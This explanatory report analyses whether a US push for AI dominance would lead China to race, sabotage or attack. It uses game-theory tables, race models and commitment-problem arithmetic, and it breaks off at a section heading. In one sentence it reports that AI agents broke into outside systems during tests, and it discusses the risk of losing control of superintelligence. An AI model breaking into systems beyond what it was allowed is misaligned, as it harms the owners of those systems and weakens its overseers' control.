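# How a US push for AI dominance can provoke rivals to race, sabotage or attack

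## The claim and the background needed to judge it

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel of 12 that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed the proposal first among the ten recommendations that the commissioners ranked as most important, and all 12 voted for the full report. The commissioners wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the AI supply chain to have a "DX" rating,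 the top grade in the Pentagon's priority system, which obliges suppliers to fill DX-rated orders before any others.

In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) responded the next day by calling an AGI race a "suicide race". He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme technological risks. He feared that whoever built AGI could lose control of it, because nobody yet knows how to control a system smarter than its makers.

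Another objection is that rivals would respond. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would let its owner overpower every other state. If so, China's planners would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their country's existence, and would have to choose between permanent subordination and acting to stop it.

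The commissioners saw China differently. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that they should expect China to surprise them at any time, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". If China will race whatever America does, American restraint gives up a lead and gains nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether an open American bid for dominance changes what Beijing does, and whether that change hurts America more than the bid helps it.

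### Four steps, and where each can break

In this report, a unilateral push is a state's open effort to reach decisive AI capability before its rivals and without agreement with them. "Decisive" means giving one state a large enough lead to overpower the others, including their nuclear deterrents.

A counter-response is anything a rival does because of the US push, so a data centre that Beijing would have built anyway does not count. The rival can race by speeding up its own work. For example, Beijing might tell state banks to finance a larger cluster of AI chips. The rival can also hinder the American project, for instance by stealing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Or it can attack, for instance by firing missiles at a data centre.

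For the push to backfire, four things have to hold.

1. The rival notices the push. An open push is hard to miss, and AI Frontiers argued that even a secret one would show in its energy use and in the movements of well-known researchers. This step can still fail in a duller way, if foreign officials hear "we will win" and take it for campaign talk.
2. The rival believes that the stakes are large and zero-sum, so that America's gain is its own loss. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that politicians without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that regards AI as a better steam engine will want plenty of it, but has no reason to bomb anyone.
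3. The rival can respond. American export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or raw materials to another country, aim at exactly this step. A rival short of chips still has cheaper routes, such as theft or distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another and so picking up some of its abilities.
4. The response costs the United States more than the push gained. To take invented numbers: if a push adds 12 months to the American lead and the Chinese reaction wins back eight, America is still four months up. The claim then fails, unless the faster pace has brought other costs, such as accidents. It also fails if China would have done the same things without any push.

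All four steps must hold for the claim to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). That is a high probability when the last step may include a war between nuclear powers. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of anyone who argues for the second step and then treats the fourth as established.

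Each counter-response also depends on different beliefs. Racing is the easiest to provoke, because a government need only think that AI is valuable and that its own programme is too slow. But racing may only reduce the American gain. A government would attack only if it believed that the United States was close to a decisive advantage and that force would work. An attack is therefore much harder to provoke, but it would do far more harm to everyone.

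### The security dilemma

The best-known reason to expect some reaction comes from the study of arms races. John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Even when no state wants a war, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them end up better armed and no safer.

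In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued that two conditions make this spiral worse. The first is that offence has the advantage, meaning that destroying the other side's forces or taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. A small lead then becomes dangerous, and striking first brings an advantage. The second is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so a state that wants only safety cannot show it. A tank division, for example, can defend a border or cross it, whereas a line of forts can only defend. Jervis called a world with both conditions doubly dangerous. When defence has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look different, states can arm without frightening each other.

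The evidence that AI would favour offence is mostly conjecture. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might help attackers invent biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers on which a nuclear deterrent depends, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Missile defence is hard to class as offensive or defensive, because its owner sees it as protection while a rival sees it as the end of its own deterrent. Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence ran them. Nobody can test this, because no such system exists. That hardly matters for the security dilemma, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

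Jervis's other condition is better supported. The same data centre can train a model that designs drugs and a model that finds holes in the software of a power grid. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and measures of what a model can do are rough, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead.

AI Frontiers was more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence project would need huge dedicated infrastructure that intelligence agencies could tell apart from ordinary AI work. That would be true of a separate government site, but it is much less true of companies that serve customers and train their next models on the same machines. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show how its computing power is divided between the two uses. According to an estimate in a Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026),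 frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to serve users.

Herz and Jervis had in mind states that would settle for safety if they could get it. Whether the United States and China are like that is a separate matter, and game theory has names for the possibilities:

- In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.
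- In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it is sure that the other will hold back, and races only out of doubt.
- In deadlock at least one side prefers racing even to mutual restraint, so reassurance changes nothing.

AI Frontiers described the US and China as being in a trust dilemma because a race to superintelligence endangers both. Kuiken's case for moving first compared an American AGI with a Chinese one and left out mutual restraint. Much of the disagreement about the US push comes from different views of which game the two countries are playing. A push does the most damage in a trust dilemma, where it makes the other side doubt US restraint and therefore race. In deadlock, if China is the side that would race anyway, a push provokes little that would not have happened without it.

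### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack hits a rival that the attacker believes is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

An attack on American data centres to stop the development of superintelligence would nearly always be preventive, because the finished system would not yet exist, let alone be about to be used. Many writers on AI, including AI Frontiers, still call such attacks "preemptive".

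The two motives need different remedies. Fear of an imminent strike can fade when a crisis ends. Fear of future weakness is harder to calm, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, and so a bargain that would avoid war fails. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. An American promise to share the benefits of AGI has the same problem, because nobody could make America keep it once America had a decisive advantage.

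Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would go this far over AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they are unsure that cyberattacks would end a rival's programme. But they allow for an exception if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Some strategists propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, in a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

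### What the United States has actually done

Private money has driven the US push for AI. The day after he took office in January 2025, Donald Trump announced his support for Stargate, a privately funded venture to build data centres, whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. AI Frontiers compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost around $30 billion, adjusted for inflation. If the investors provide what they promised, Stargate would cost roughly three to seventeen times as much.

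The government's role has been to remove obstacles. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. On 23 July Trump signed one order to speed up federal permits for data centres and another to export American AI technology, including chips, models and standards, to allies and partners. The White House lists both orders on the front page of an official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, alongside the Genesis Mission of 24 November 2025, which joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

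Trump's order compared Genesis with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, a comparison that foreign intelligence analysts are likely to notice. But Genesis aims to apply AI to scientific problems, not to build AGI, and its funding is well below the scale of the private AI effort. Townhall put the value of the computing power that leading developers have committed to Genesis at $2.4 billion.

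The administration's language has been less restrained than its policy. In September 2026, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this alongside his insistence that America leads China and will continue to. On 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On the official site, the administration now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it.

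Under the same heading, the site offers AI lessons for schoolchildren, so this official use of "super intelligence" covers AI of every kind and is broader than what researchers call superintelligence. A reader in Beijing has to work out whether the US government means to win in AI generally or in superintelligence, and a translation may well lose the distinction.

There were signs of restraint that same autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI joined its competitor Anthropic in pledging to slow development and paused training of its most capable models. AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Leading AI executives then signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month.

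In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The Force coordinates policy, although its name suggests a weapons programme. It has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, model standards and the effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

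By early December, the companies had promised the government that they would have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. A committee to oversee the teams is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

None of this amounts to the programme the Commission proposed. In a state-run crash programme, the government makes AGI the goal, pays for it and controls the result. Firms choose their own goals and raise most of the money in company-led acceleration with state backing, while the government speeds up permits, protects the technology and voices its support.

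The use of private contractors does not show whether a project is run by the government or by companies. Kuiken pointed out to Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also ran on contracts with industry. The distinction depends on who directs the work and who holds the finished system, and so far companies do both. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the same arrangement in November 2026, when he launched a task force against theft and misuse of the technology and said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". Novak quotes the line with some weariness in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*.

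As of early December 2026, no public announcement had confirmed a state-run crash programme. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes investigations of chip sales to China, tighter export controls and safety bills in Washington. The idea of a crash programme still has supporters. Randall Schriver and Kuiken, who defended it to Axios in 2025, were chair and vice chair of the USCC when it issued its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, which includes a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights".

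Silence is weak evidence about a secret project, of course. Roosevelt's government hid the original one from the public and from most of Congress.

A rival would probably find a state-run AI programme easier to bargain over or attack than company-led development. The government could call off its own programme as part of a deal, and the programme would probably have only a few sites worth attacking. Company-led development is spread over several firms and many sites, so it is a poor target for a single strike, and a president who wanted to reassure Beijing could not simply order it to stop.

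## Models of the race: how a gain turns into a loss once the rival reacts

A bet can look profitable until one counts what the other players will do about it. Mateusz, in a post for the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates four claims behind the American case for racing:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
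- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- The attempt is still America's best bet after its rivals have reacted.

The first three can all be true while the fourth is false. Judging the fourth requires working out what China would do with and without the push, and game theory is the usual tool for that.

### Three games, three reactions

In the tables below, the United States chooses a row and China chooses a column. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and their ranking matters more than their size.

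| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here China does better by racing whatever America does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if America holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if America races. An American push therefore doesn't change China's choice, and it raises America's result from 0 to 1. But by pushing, America misses the chance of an agreement that punishes cheating by more than one point, which would have given each side 3.

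| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. China's choice depends on the probability *p* that it gives to American restraint. Holding back earns it 3*p* on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it holds back if *p* is above one half. Suppose Beijing puts *p* at 0.7. It holds back, because it expects 2.1 from doing so and 1.7 from racing. Then Washington announces that it means to win, and Beijing's estimate drops to 0.2. Holding back is now worth 0.6 and racing 1.2, so China races, and America gets 1 when it could have had 3. People who said beforehand that China was racing will then think they were right, although it began racing only after the announcement.

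| Deadlock | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In this version, China prefers a mutual race (3) to mutual restraint (2). The American payoffs are the same as in the trust dilemma, so the US would still prefer mutual restraint. However, it should race, because if China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

So the same push gains a point in two of the games and loses two points in the other. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which table describes the world.

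Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone racer gets 4. If it has an even chance of losing control of its AI, an outcome worth 0, its expected payoff falls to 2, the same as in the trust dilemma. With the other numbers held fixed, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control passes 25 per cent. Some models cover both games, including, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. That model takes account of what states believe about the costs and timing of AGI, and of what the investment earns along the way.

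### How careful can a leader afford to be?

The tables cover only the choice of whether to race, but in practice a leader also decides how much caution to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that decision.

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

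Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*.

1. The rival can overtake only by being less careful than the leader by more than *D*. So the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − *D*.
2. If it holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival then gets 1 − *e*. It expects *s*(1 − *e*).
3. It holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.
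4. The leader's own expected payoff is *s*. It therefore chooses the highest safety that does not tempt the rival: *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if that ratio is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the algebra. They also explain that past that point, the rival's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

The formula shows how a push can achieve its goal and still backfire. One example starts with a lead of 0.20 and enmity of 0.40.

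| | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Safety *s*, also the leader's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Push, no reaction | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Push makes the rival hostile | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Rival also closes the gap | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% |

In the second row, the push looks like a clear success because the leader is further ahead and can be more cautious. In the third row, the leader is still further ahead than when it started, but its expected payoff has halved. This is because a rival desperate not to lose will take extreme risks to win, and the leader has to drop its own precautions to stay ahead. The rival's catch-up in the last row does comparatively little extra damage.

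A push benefits the country making it if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. This one raised the lead by a quarter, so an increase in enmity from 0.40 to 0.50 would have been enough to cancel the gain. Only the rival's enmity matters, because it enters the derivation through the rival's decision in step 2. Beijing's beliefs about what America would do with a victory can therefore matter as much as the number of chips in American data centers.

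These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a lead or enmity on a scale like this. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, so the example depends on an extra assumption that a push would raise it. The model also has only one round, in which neither side can build up its lead, steal from the other, attack it or strike a bargain. It assumes that a disaster is as bad for the leader as for everyone else, and that no team would prefer a disaster to another team's success.

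Their other results are relevant to company-led development and to secrecy. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ = 1 and enmity is at its highest, their formulas put the chance of disaster at 67 per cent for two fully informed teams and 83 per cent for five. A push spread over several American companies may therefore be riskier than a single project, at least if the companies are as hostile to each other as to China, though that much hostility seems unlikely.

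Two teams are safer if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Their chance of disaster in the same setting is then 50 per cent. Knowing more adds risk because teams can discover that they are almost equally capable.

A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), qualifies this with a model of states that implement a dangerous military technology. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that openness can lower the risk as well as raise it, because states may find that they are far apart and compete less. If the United States advertises a lead, it could therefore calm a China that is far behind but alarm one that is close. By most accounts, China is closer to the United States in AI models than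 it was in, say, stealth aircraft.

### The Manhattan Trap

Armstrong's model takes the danger of the technology as given. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to derive it from the racers' own beliefs. The paper grants two assumptions for the sake of argument: that the first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Without that advantage there would be no reason to race, and rivals would join the race only if they were states of this kind.

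They argue that the advantage will be decisive only if AI improves in a leap, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement. They then identify three dangers.

The first danger is war, since Beijing would see an American project as a threat to China's existence, as AI Frontiers also argued. America could escape this danger only in three cases. Beijing might not understand what superintelligence means, but then China would not be racing. It might not know how far the project had got, but that would require a level of secrecy that Katzke and Futerman think unattainable. Or it might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem either, because stopping China from keeping up by stealing the results gives it more reason to attack.

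The next risk is loss of control, because an AI that could overpower any army could also overpower the army of the state that built it. The sudden jump in capability that would make the AI decisive would also leave its makers the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely its makers are to lose control, but they argue that if AI is as militarily decisive as the racers assume, losing control is more likely and much worse.

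The last danger is that a few officials or executives in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which makes it a poor way to defend democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. In their illustrative table, each side gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from being the only one to hold back. This reading assumes the table lists the column player's payoff first. If it lists the row player's first, as is usual, there is no dilemma, because each side does better by holding back whatever the other does. With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The wider the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and a race, the less a state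 needs to trust its rival before holding back.

In a second example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Its distrust therefore leads it to build. It would stop if inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

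The argument is strong against someone who believes in a decisive advantage and ignores how China would see it. The step from "very dangerous" to "trust dilemma" is weaker. The danger has to make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, and the three dangers do not settle whether it lowers the value that far. Suppose a leader values a controlled victory at 20, restraint at 10 and ruin at zero. If she puts the chance of ruin at 30 per cent, racing alone is worth 14 to her, which is still more than restraint, so she faces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman need decision-makers to believe the odds of ruin are high, but decline to estimate those odds.

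Those people may also have different interests from their citizens. A president or a general secretary could gain enormously from winning, while the whole population bears the risk. The third danger, a concentration of power, strengthens this objection because whoever would hold the power benefits even though a democracy loses. Companies add pressure too, since they profit from each new model well before anyone reaches superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own model, which treats each country as a single rational actor. A governing party facing an election may give little weight to its country's long-term interest.

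### What verification would have to do

A natural remedy for a trust dilemma is to let each side check on the other. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they expose it to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this balance is easiest to achieve when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy.

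Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. But like AI Frontiers, they expect a superintelligence project to stand out, because it would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. The economy would not depend on it either, since it would not yet have produced anything. States could make inspection easier by keeping training clusters separate from the machines that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips would catch some of what satellites miss.

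But if every improvement in a commercial model is also a step towards superintelligence, there may be no separate project to find. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the plan would weaken if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made large sites unnecessary, which Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run. A government could also hide a data centre in a factory that already draws a lot of power.

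Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race is dangerous assumes that AI improves rapidly. Faster improvement makes both sides want a treaty more, but it also gives inspectors less time to catch a violation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of an American lead, thinks arms control would collapse because "breakout" is too easy. If a few months' lead is decisive, a state that cheats needs to stay hidden only for those few months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 chapter of his online series *Situational Awareness*, he contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. The two superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained either side very little.

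The long time it takes to build a data centre helps somewhat, because inspectors could spot a new one early. But a company that already has the machines could move them from serving customers to a secret training run far more quickly. A workable treaty would therefore have to cover existing chips as well as new data centres.

Even well-meaning rivals have trouble stopping if they cannot monitor each other well. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is an economic model of competing AI firms that share the risk of a common disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others do. With imperfect monitoring, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on and waits for another to stop first.

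### The case for a wide lead

Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly because he does not want the Chinese Communist Party to gain a military lead from superintelligence. In 1991 Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. *The Free World Must Prevail* puts the deaths at 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would give as great an advantage as the coalition had.

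He also argues that a large lead makes AI development safer, which is harder to answer because he starts from the same fear as his opponents. Controlling superhuman systems may require the leader to stop at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, or to put much of its computing power into safety research. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead. If its lead were only two months, it would end the pause four months behind, so it would not stop. He therefore considers a close race the most dangerous situation.

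Armstrong's formula agrees with him. For a given enmity, safety rises in step with the lead.

Aschenbrenner proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would join an American-led system of safety rules and nonproliferation. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, and he admits that the incentives for a first strike will at first be "tremendous". But China would get the offer just when its motive for striking was greatest, and the commitment problem would make the offer hard to believe.

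He also makes much better security a condition of the push, which enthusiasts tend to leave out. He considered security at American laboratories so poor in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished weights. Without that improvement, the push would advance China's AI as well as America's.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use "robust military superiority" to pressure other countries, and would offer a growing circle of them a share in the benefits in exchange for their support. A coalition has more chips, money and talent than the United States alone, and fewer rivals outside it.

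In terms of Armstrong's model, the two halves of this plan work against each other. A believable offer to share lowers enmity, and so reduces the risk a losing rival is willing to take. But the essay also expresses hope for an "eternal 1991", as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. For Americans, 1991 was the year their last great rival disappeared, but Chinese Communists remember it as the year a ruling party much like their own lost its country. In September 2026, Amodei himself called for the leading companies to slow down.

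Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum answered such arguments in a 2025 paper, *Against racing to AGI*, and have since developed their reply with Matthew Rendall. The three argue that a race takes time and money away from safety research, makes joint work on safety harder and hides the risks from public debate, and that espionage may make any lead short-lived. They also doubt three assumptions that Aschenbrenner's argument needs: that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, that Washington could then either frighten Beijing into a safety regime or overthrow its government with bearable losses, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration, they write, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

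The last doubt is the most serious, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down when it matters. The objection is to a particular government, though, and governments change. Rendall and his co-authors would prefer Washington to publish whatever it learns about controlling AI. During the Cold War, Washington told Moscow about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, reasoning that a Soviet accident would endanger everyone.

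Mateusz doubts that winning the race would let the United States dominate China. A much stronger country often still can't impose its will on an opponent, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A push for AI dominance might leave it well ahead of China but still unable to dictate terms, with both countries better armed and more afraid than before.

### Which numbers favour which side

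Roussel's model lets us compare most of these arguments. Two states each choose between pausing and racing. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing control does harm *C* to both states, and *C* can be larger than 1. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (winner takes all). The model also includes uncertainty about whether a given lead will be enough to win. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned. But anyone can check the formulas with a calculator, and they do not always favour the same side.

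In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), both race if the cost of losing control, *C*, is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those limits they are in a trust dilemma and could do either. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower limit drops to about 0.8. Two states that put *C* at 1.2 could therefore agree to pause if they thought the loser would keep 30 per cent of the prize, but would race if they thought it would get nothing. A government that publicly says the winner of the AI race takes everything pushes its rival towards believing that the loser gets nothing.

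The results for *C* = 2, with the other settings unchanged, show what a lead does.

| Situation | What happens | Chance of losing control | US payoff | China's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead, mutual trust | Both pause | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No lead, no trust | Both race | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| US lead of 0.2 | US pauses, China races | 6% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| China cuts the lead to 0.1 | Both race | 15% | 0.32 | −0.07 |

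Aschenbrenner is right if the alternative is a race between equals. Compared with that race, the lead roughly quadruples the American payoff and cuts the danger by more than half, because the United States is then far enough ahead to pause even while China races. With a lead of 0.4, the danger would fall to about 1 per cent.

Compared with mutual trust, the lead raises the US payoff only from 0.50 to 0.51, cuts China's by more than half, and raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 6 per cent. Even that small gain depends on the lead lasting. Once China halves it, the United States no longer dares to pause, both sides race, and the US payoff falls well below what trust would have given, though it stays above the payoff from a race between equals.

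Catching up halfway would also leave China worse off, because it would end the American pause. A Chinese government that took the danger as seriously as the US does would stay where it was. One that took it about half as seriously, with *C* below roughly 1.1, would gain by drawing level, even if that meant a full race. The value of a push to each side therefore depends on how much the other fears the technology itself.

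The laggard in these models calmly calculates its best move, which a real one may not do. The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have studied AI races with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked for others instead of computing the best one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind developed AI less safely. If governments behave the same way, a push that widens the lead makes the rival more reckless just as the leader becomes able to take more care.

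*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more reassuring about trailing states. If two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is weak, the trailing state deploys a risky technology only if it has caught up with the leader. China is not weak, so a US push could rely on this result only if hostility stayed moderate, and an open bid for dominance puts that at risk.

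## When a rival would sabotage or attack: theory and its critics

In most of these models, the players can only race or hold back. A real government that sees itself losing can also use force to stop the leader. Political scientists studied this option long before AI, starting from the puzzle of why states fight at all.

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could both do better by dividing whatever was in dispute to match those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments fail to do this. Each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff about them. Some settlements also fail because one side will later be strong enough to break them. This is called the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced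 AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the greater danger.

AI could also make the first problem worse. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised it. Both governments could then expect to win.

Better intelligence would help with that, but it would do nothing to solve the commitment problem. Even if Beijing knew exactly how strong America was about to become, nothing would hold a future president to today's terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. Roughly, bargaining breaks down when one side would lose more from the shift than from a war.

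### A worked case

In an example with invented numbers, the present is worth 1 and the future 10, because whoever ends up dominant will stay dominant for a long time. China is the state that fears decline, and *p* is its estimate of the chance that the American project will give the US a decisive advantage.

If China fights now, it wins with probability 0.5. The winner takes both the present and the future, together worth 11. China loses *c* from the war either way, so it can expect 0.5 × 11 − *c*, or 5.5 − *c*.

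If China waits, America keeps the peace by conceding all of the present, which is worth 1. If the project then fails, the two countries share the future equally and China gets 5. If it succeeds, China gets nothing more, because America can no longer be held to any promise. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 5(1 − *p*), or 6 − 5*p*.

| China's estimate of *p* | Waiting | Fighting, if war costs 3 | Fighting, if war costs 5 |
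|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If fighting a war would lose China 3 points, attacking is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.7. If it would lose China 5 points, attacking is never worthwhile, even if China is certain that America will succeed. In general, China attacks if 5*p* is greater than *c* + 0.5. Here 5*p* is what China expects to lose from the shift in power, *c* is what it would lose by fighting, and 0.5 is what it gives up by refusing the American concession.

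A fairly small guarantee would remove China's motive for war. If China could count on 15 per cent of the future whatever happened, waiting would be worth at least 2.5. If fighting reduced its payoff by 3, China would then gain nothing from war at any value of *p*. America would give up little by offering this guarantee, but nothing could enforce it.

A rival is more likely to attack if it believes the project would give the United States a decisive advantage, and less likely if it fears nuclear retaliation or doubts that the project will succeed. American leaders can raise *p*, the rival's estimate of the project's chance of success, just by boasting, even if no American laboratory has made any further progress.

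### If a strike only buys time

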